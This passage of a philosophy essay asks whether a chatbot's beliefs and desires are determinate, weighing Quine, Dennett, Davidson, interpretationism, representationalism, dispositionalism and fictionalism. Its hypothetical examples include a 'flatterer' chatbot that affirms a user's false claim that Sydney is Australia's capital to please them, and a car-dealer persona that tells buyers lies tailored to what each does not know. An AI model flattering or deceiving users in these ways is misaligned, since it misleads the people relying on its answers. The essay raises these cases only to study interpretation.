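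Goals raise the same problem. A model that has apparently settled on "hat" as the last word of a rhyme may also keep "cat" as an option, which affects how it writes the line, so one could conclude that it never committed to "hat". Friedman and Duede answer that people who make plans often keep a fallback, and that one would have to see how the model behaves in a range of situations to know which description is better.

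Friedman and Duede take their method from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Research on electric fish illustrates the method. These fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another, and researchers first studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. By watching fish hunt, they learned that these broad signals mainly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to observe language models under varied training, prompts, tools and contexts before looking for mechanisms. They recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability or trait in question.

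Relying only on behaviour, as Quine's translator of "gavagai" had to, does not bring the indeterminacy back for belief and acceptance, because the two predict different behaviour when the stakes change. The choice between them is only underdetermined until someone runs the test. For the three doors, no behavioural test could be severe, because the swapped interpretation passes whenever the obvious one does. Both interpretations predict that "FRONT is OPEN" will become active when an experimenter opens the front door, so this result counts against the swap only if causal links help to fix content.

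The trade-off between belief and desire is harder to deal with, because behaviour alone cannot rule out credences and values that are rescaled to offset each other. An internal measure of credence could rule them out, but Friedman and Duede's argument implies that researchers need behaviour to show that it measures credence and not acceptance or something else. This circularity may be manageable, since scientists often calibrate two imperfect instruments against each other, but it means that combining internal and behavioural evidence does not guarantee a single log.

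Friedman and Duede are willing to do without a log. They allow that internal methods may produce important results, but think researchers can answer many practical questions without deciding what a model believes. For example, they restate the finding that long conversations change models' beliefs as a finding about what models report and do. This avoids the indeterminacy but gives up much of what made a log attractive. A record of a system's goals might help people predict what it would do in a situation nobody had tested, whereas Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

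## Whether any fact settles which interpretation is correct

There must be a correct interpretation for a thought log to record, or for anyone to find out whether the chatbot that agreed about Sydney had changed its mind. Some philosophers think nothing makes one interpretation correct. Others think the best theory of the chatbot's behaviour settles which one is correct, or that the states inside its network do. Most of these views are older than language models, and their standard examples are about people.

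### Brown and Jones bet on Ella

Quine thought that no fact settles which interpretation is correct. He held that if the physical facts don't fix the facts about a subject, there are no facts about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with temperature. The average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fixes how hot the gas is, so there are facts about temperature. Quine thought that physical facts don't fix meaning in this way. Two translators could agree on physics and on how to translate everything a speaker says about rain and rabbits, yet one could attribute ordinary physics to him and the other a bizarre theory that fits the same observations.

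Robert Kirk objects that the bizarre theory is unnecessary to the argument. Indeterminacy follows without it if the speaker's responses to what is in front of him are the only facts about translation, and the argument fails if there are other facts. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object that Quine's conclusion would also apply to our own words, yet people seem to know what they themselves mean and believe without studying their own behaviour. This objection is serious for people but much less so for language models. When a chatbot says that it believes Canberra is the capital, a tendency to say what pleases users might explain the statement.

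In his 1991 article *Real Patterns*, Dennett reaches a conclusion like Quine's by imagining two people, Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some details, and they bet on what she will do. In an invented run of 1,000 bets, both are right on 850, both are wrong on 50, and each is right on 50 that the other gets wrong. Each is then right 900 times and treats the misses as noise. If Brown did better whenever the bet was about food, Jones could learn from that, but Dennett supposes that their wins follow no such pattern.

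The disagreements can be serious. Brown may predict that Ella will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown is right about that, but Jones has been right just as often about other things, and Dennett thinks that nothing deeper makes either interpretation the true one. He still thinks that some interpretations are wrong, such as one that explains away a failed prediction by claiming that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

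Dennett accepts that the details of Ella's last moments would favour Brown, but argues that using them means tracing physical causes instead of interpreting an agent, and that both men had agreed to ignore such details in return for quick predictions. This is fair to Jones, but it shows only that the method he and Brown share can't decide between them. Anyone who thinks that Ella's beliefs are in her brain will still want to look there.

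Researchers also can't rerun Ella's life, but they can return a model to the moment before a disputed choice and run it a thousand times. Suppose one interpretation predicts that Anna's chatbot will help her write a petition, another predicts that it will refuse, and it helps in 520 of the thousand runs. An interpretation that predicts roughly even odds is better than both. Reruns should therefore break many of the ties Dennett describes, because they show how much of a failed prediction was really due to noise.

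Predictions can't decide between interpretations that predict the same odds. In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its steps are errors. He thinks the question of which program it really is has no answer. Likewise, if a chatbot sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney", one interpreter might see an honest assistant that occasionally gives in, and another a flatterer that occasionally fails to flatter.

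### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson accepted that rival interpretations could be equally good but thought this mostly harmless. Water freezes at 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. He took the same view of swaps like the one with the three doors. An interpreter could even take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, as long as she kept to one scheme.

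Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures because the rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts every reading on one scale into exactly one reading on the other. Several of the rival interpretations of chatbots can also be converted into each other by a rule. For the kidney patients, we multiplied the odds by four and adjusted the costs to match. For the chatbot that agrees about Sydney, we swapped its credences and rescaled its values. If Davidson is right, neither version is more correct than the other, just as 0°C is no more correct than 32°F as the freezing point of water.

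But converting a temperature to another scale never makes a true reading false, whereas changing how we interpret a chatbot can change whether its belief is accurate. A chatbot with credence 0.8 that Sydney is the capital is badly mistaken, and one with credence 0.2 is roughly right. The two interpretations of the woman who calls emeralds "blue" differ in the same way, although Davidson thought that nothing decides between them. If both interpretations of the chatbot are correct, it thinks both that Sydney is probably the capital and that it probably isn't. We avoid this kind of contradiction with temperature by naming the scale. We could likewise say that the chatbot believes something "on scheme 2", but someone deciding whether to trust it with a hotel booking would still want to know what it believes.

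The comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius works even less well when the rival interpretations differ over who holds the beliefs. Anna's chatbot might favour a ban on plastics while Ben's, which runs on the same model, opposes one. We can convert "Anna's instance favours the ban" into "the model favours the ban in Anna's conversation", and back again, without losing any of the opinions. But the conversion changes the number of believers and whether anyone is being inconsistent. If the model is the believer, it holds two opinions that it ought to reconcile, whereas if each instance is a believer, they merely disagree. Converting between Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't change how many things have a temperature.

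Davidson's defenders could answer that the same object can be one pack and fifty-two cards. That is true, but counting believers involves a standard of rationality, which counting packs or cards does not. Another version of the model view attributes a single undecided opinion to the model. This version doesn't allow even a partial conversion, because nobody could work out from "undecided" which user will get which answer.

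Dennett rejects the analogy for another reason. Brown and Jones sometimes make different bets, which using different temperature scales would never lead them to do. Some competing interpretations of the car dealer also lead to different predictions. If the model believes the car is worth $6,000 and is only playing the dealer, it should behave differently when someone calls off the act than if there are no beliefs behind the character. These are ordinary competing hypotheses, and a test might decide between them.

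### Scoring the convert and the flatterer

Goldstein and Lederman think the best theory of a system's behaviour settles which interpretation is correct. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they require only that an interpretation predict a system's actions "sufficiently well". *Where is the Mind?* lists the criteria as predictive accuracy, power and tractability. Lederman and Mahowald use roughly the same criteria: accurate predictions, wide coverage and ease of use.

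Goldstein calls this "objective interpretationism" in the comment where he compares beliefs to tectonic plates. In reply, pauldfr suggests that the plates are more than a convenient way of talking because geologists infer that they exist as causes. He wonders whether beliefs without inner representations can pass the same test. Dennett has an answer. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by there will come to believe there is free food. Changing the sign's meaning affects the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. For Dennett, anyone who has found a pattern that predicts such differences has found a cause.

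The best argument for setting a standard of this kind is that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behaviour, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, so an interpreter needs some account of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. Predictability isn't enough, because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The criteria do rule out many rival interpretations. For GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions about kidney patients, the interpretation with shifted odds predicts the same choices as the face-value one but needs a correction for every stated cost, bet and probability. The two are equal on accuracy and power, but the face-value interpretation is more tractable, so it is better if tractability counts at all.

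Sometimes no interpretation is at least as good as the others on every criterion. In an invented example, one interpretation describes the Sydney chatbot as a convert, which comes to believe whatever a user insists on and wants to be accurate. The other describes it as a flatterer, which keeps its original belief and wants to please, but less so when a mistake would cost the user money. The flatterer interpretation correctly predicts the hotel booking in Canberra, but it is harder to apply and makes no prediction when the cost to the user is unclear.

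| | Convert | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Power | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Tractability | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Total with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

If accuracy has weight *a* and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the convert scores 0.9 − 0.15*a* and the flatterer scores 0.7 + 0.25*a*. The totals are equal when *a* is 1/2. So the same chatbot, with nothing about it changed, believes that Sydney is the capital if *a* is less than 1/2 and that Canberra is if *a* is greater.

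Goldstein and Lederman's requirement that predictions only be good enough doesn't help much, because the result depends on the pass mark. With equal weights and a pass mark of 0.80, only the convert passes. With a pass mark of 0.75 both do, and the chatbot seems to have incompatible beliefs. A better reply is that sciences face the same trade-offs, and further evidence often produces a theory that wins on every criterion. That may well happen here too, at least for accuracy and power. Tractability is harder to settle this way because it depends on who is making the predictions. Someone with a computer and plenty of patience would give it less weight, and it would be odd if a chatbot's opinion about Australia depended on how good its users were at arithmetic. An interpretationist could accept that there is no fact of the matter when two interpretations score about the same, but maintain that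 most cases aren't like that.

### Looking inside the network

A representationalist would expect the convert and the flatterer to differ internally, regardless of their scores. *Where is the Mind?* describes a user who mentions something personal that the model brings up later. An interpretationist might say that something in the system formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for an internal state that has the right content and helps produce the reply. With the Sydney chatbot, a representationalist would look for a state representing Canberra as the capital and check whether it affects where the chatbot books the hotel.

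Goldstein and Levinstein draw on different theories of representation for five conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a representation. The state should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have arisen through something like natural selection, which training arguably is. They argue that language models meet all five. In the network trained on Othello, for instance, probes misclassify the state of a square only 1.7% of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein think belief also requires stable dispositions to act, so a network that stored "Canberra" and never used it wouldn't believe anything about Canberra.

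This view is attractive because it would explain why talk of belief works so well. On Jerry Fodor's version, as Dennett describes it, the rough pattern we see in people's behaviour comes from an exact pattern in the brain with noise added. Dennett illustrates the alternative with pictures of vertical stripes. He made some by drawing stripes exactly ten dots wide and scattering random dots over them. He made the others by starting with smudges of dots that were densest in certain places and sharpening the contrast until edges appeared. The results look much alike, although only the first pictures began with exact stripes. Dennett and Paul Churchland suspect that beliefs are like the sharpened smudges, in that what goes on in the brain is complicated and graded but looks definite because people have to express it in separate words.

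A chatbot's network might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.45, but the user sees only one of them. If everything else inside the network were equally mixed, examining it would suggest that the chatbot had no definite belief. A representationalist can accept that as an answer, even though it wouldn't show whether the chatbot had changed its belief or was only agreeing to please the user.

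In practice, it is hard to know which internal state to look at. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can identify a belief inside a network only by studying behaviour, and they consider the current internal methods too fragile. Even in the conversation about chakras, where researchers could read all of the model's activity, it remained unclear whether the reversed probe had tracked a belief. Still, this shows only that the right state is hard to find. If a well-tested measure of credence kept favouring Canberra while the chatbot said "Sydney", and changing the state it measured changed the hotel booking, the convert interpretation would be very hard to defend.

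### Plaid dungarees

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that belief consists of dispositions rather than anything deeper. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on. He compares this to being an extravert. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert just means having the dispositions, and a person can have some of them and lack others. If belief works the same way, some questions about what someone believes have no yes-or-no answer.

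Schwitzgebel's account also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, so for machines he introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief* if it usually asserts a claim when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and does all this fairly stably unless it gets new evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard accounts based only on behavioural dispositions as close to interpretationism, differing mainly in emphasis.

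The Sydney chatbot only partly satisfies these conditions. It will probably name Sydney again if the same user asks, but it may book the hotel in Canberra, and in a new conversation it will name Canberra. On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have listed these dispositions, there may be no further question about whether it really believes* that Sydney is the capital.

Schwitzgebel's own examples come from March 2025. ChatGPT 4.5 kept changing its answer about whether waffles were better than eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named iron as the element two places to the right of manganese, then counted along the table in the same reply and arrived at cobalt. He concluded that the models probably had no beliefs* on these subjects, though they might well have one about the capital of France. Models have become much more consistent since then, as the sixteen questions about kidney patients showed, so fewer of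 their answers now fall in between.

Some philosophers, including Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, have called this sort of view unscientific because it leaves out the underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel's reply seems good. He argues that a science of those mechanisms would be a science of humans, or of mammals, whereas an account of belief in general should also cover aliens and machines. He adds that personality psychology is no less scientific for staying at the level of dispositions.

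The trade-off between belief and desire causes Schwitzgebel more trouble. He allows that dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might praise them to a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair, and this doesn't count against the belief that they are hideous. When the chatbot says "Sydney" to an insistent user, we have to decide whether it lacks the disposition to say "Canberra" or is holding back out of politeness. That depends on what it wants, which was half of the original question. Schwitzgebel could answer that desires are patterns of dispositions too, and that the desire to be polite may also be only partly present.

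### Crotone and the Italian boot

A sixth answer is that belief talk about chatbots is a useful fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a related claim about chatbots' words. On most theories, words mean something only if the speaker has intentions, follows social conventions, or has the right causal connection to what the words are about. Mallory argues that the chatbots of the time met none of these requirements, so their output was literally meaningless. Yet a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. To explain this, Mallory proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks.

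Such games can teach people about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, listeners learn where it is without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory uses the same idea to defend the secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum. The secretary knew that ELIZA was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. He thought that users like her were deluded. Mallory thinks she may have been imagining a listener, much as people do at the theatre.

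Mallory leaves open whether a network contains representations, so applying his account to belief is a further step. On that extended account, "the chatbot thinks Sydney is the capital" is a move in a game of make-believe that conveys something true about a program. Two people with different interpretations could then both be right, because they would be playing different games. They could still make mistakes, just as someone who pictures Italy as a boot would be wrong to put Crotone on the heel. The facts would rule out many games but would not single out one as correct.

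A fictionalist has to explain why this fiction predicts behaviour so well. Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but not by betting on them. An up-to-date nautical chart helps a sailor off the coast of Maine more than a road map of Kansas does, because the chart represents those waters accurately. If attributing beliefs helps people win bets about what chatbots will do, the attributions look more like the chart. The fictionalist can reply that calling Italy a boot is useful because Italy really has that shape. But then fictionalists and interpretationists accept the same patterns and mostly disagree about whether to call them beliefs.

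*Where is the Mind?* notes that someone who treats a model's mental states as a useful fiction must still decide which outputs belong to the same mind. For example, they would have to decide whether Anna and Ben were talking to one fictional adviser or two. Mallory applied the theory only to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and allowed that later systems might have intentions or follow conventions.

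### What the best interpretations share

Accepting that some facts about a chatbot's beliefs are indeterminate doesn't require accepting that all of them are. A standard treatment of vague words also applies to belief attributions. A man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because different reasonable definitions give different results. But he is definitely either bald or not bald, because that is true on every definition. Likewise, we can count an attribution as determinately true if all the best interpretations include it, determinately false if they all exclude it, and indeterminate otherwise. Lewis's account of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories works the same way.

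How much remains settled about a subject's beliefs depends on how much the best interpretations differ. Dennett supposes that Brown and Jones agree about most of what Ella believes. Lewis was more optimistic. His constraints require an interpretation to make Karl rational and generally truthful, to give him the beliefs and desires he ought to have in his circumstances, and to assign his words simple and uniform meanings. Lewis doubted that two interpretations could meet all these constraints perfectly and still differ radically. If somebody found such a pair, he would conclude that we had overlooked a constraint, which makes his position hard to refute.

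"Best" has to mean best given all the facts, including the results of tests that nobody has run. Otherwise we would count our own ignorance as indeterminacy. Suppose every possible test of the Sydney chatbot still left a range of possible credences *c* and desires *w*. In the simple algebra, where being right is worth the same whether or not the claim is true, every remaining pair satisfies *c* > 1/2 − *w*/2. It is then determinate that the chatbot either thinks Sydney is probably the capital or values agreeing to some degree, though neither of these need be determinate by itself. It is also determinate, whatever weight we give to accuracy, that the chatbot started out believing that Canberra was the capital, because the convert and flatterer interpretations agree on this.

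In the car example, suppose the chatbot tells buyers A and B different lies, each suited to what that buyer doesn't know. The parrot view predicts this badly, so it isn't among the best interpretations. On all of the best interpretations, something in the system has accurate beliefs about the car and about what each buyer knows, but they may differ on whether the believer is the model or the dealer. If no fact about role play decides that, it is determinate that there is a believer but indeterminate which thing it is. The thinning hair example has the same structure.

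In twenty questions, every way of completing the character gives it an object that is not alive, is bigger than a football, belongs indoors and uses no electricity. The object is a piano in only some of these completions, so whether it is a piano is indeterminate. In every completion the character has thought of exactly one object, but there is no object that it has determinately thought of. The evidence suggests that the model itself never chose an object in the ordinary version of the game, where it keeps no hidden note.

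We still have to decide which interpretations to include. If the swapped interpretations of the three doors count among the best, it is indeterminate which door the model has in mind. Excluding them requires a further principle, such as a requirement of causal contact or Lewis's preference for natural properties. The choice also depends on the weights, since someone who treats every weight for accuracy between 0.4 and 0.6 as acceptable has to include both the convert and the flatterer. But this choice is less drastic than choosing a single winner, because adding an interpretation can make a settled attribution unsettled but can't reverse it.

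### Whether people are any different

If people's beliefs are just as unsettled, this indeterminacy is not special to machines. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member objects that language models may not have beliefs as people do. The speaker answers that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either. People's answers depend on how they are asked, and the beliefs they report don't always explain their decisions. Smolin and Wilder likewise point out that people fall for framing effects and break the rules of probability. Wilder adds that nobody fully meets the standards of rationality that interpreters use, so failing to meet them is not by itself a reason to deny that a model has beliefs. People and models therefore seem to differ in consistency only by degree, and the best models may not differ much from people.

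Researchers can copy, rerun and inspect a model, which gives them far more evidence than they could get about Ella, so fewer questions should stay open for lack of evidence. If two interpretations of a model were still tied after all that, the tie would be better evidence of real indeterminacy than any we have about a human being. But we know much less about what models want, and we can't rely on what they tell us about themselves as much as we usually can with people.

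Chatbots differ from people on the question of who holds a belief. A person's body, memories and character normally go together, so we rarely have to decide which of them makes someone the same believer. In a chatbot their counterparts are routinely separated, since one set of weights serves many conversations with separate memories, and a persona can change within a single conversation. Wilder observes that a model's traits come in human-like bundles, but that it switches between bundles in ways that people don't. A person who could be copied would raise the same problem, as the uploaded engineer in *Pantheon* does, so the difference may not lie in the nature of belief. In practice it is still a difference in kind, because no human adviser has ever held a million conversations at once with no memory shared between them.

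Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. It might then be better to ask how to redesign the concepts. Schwitzgebel expects the concepts to change without much planning. If someone moves a patient's pills and a nursing robot goes to the old drawer, people will find it natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are still there, and eventually few will bother to qualify the word "thinks". Such a change could settle some questions that now have no definite answer. It would probably help less with chatbots than with robots, because everyone can see which robot the belief is being attributed to.
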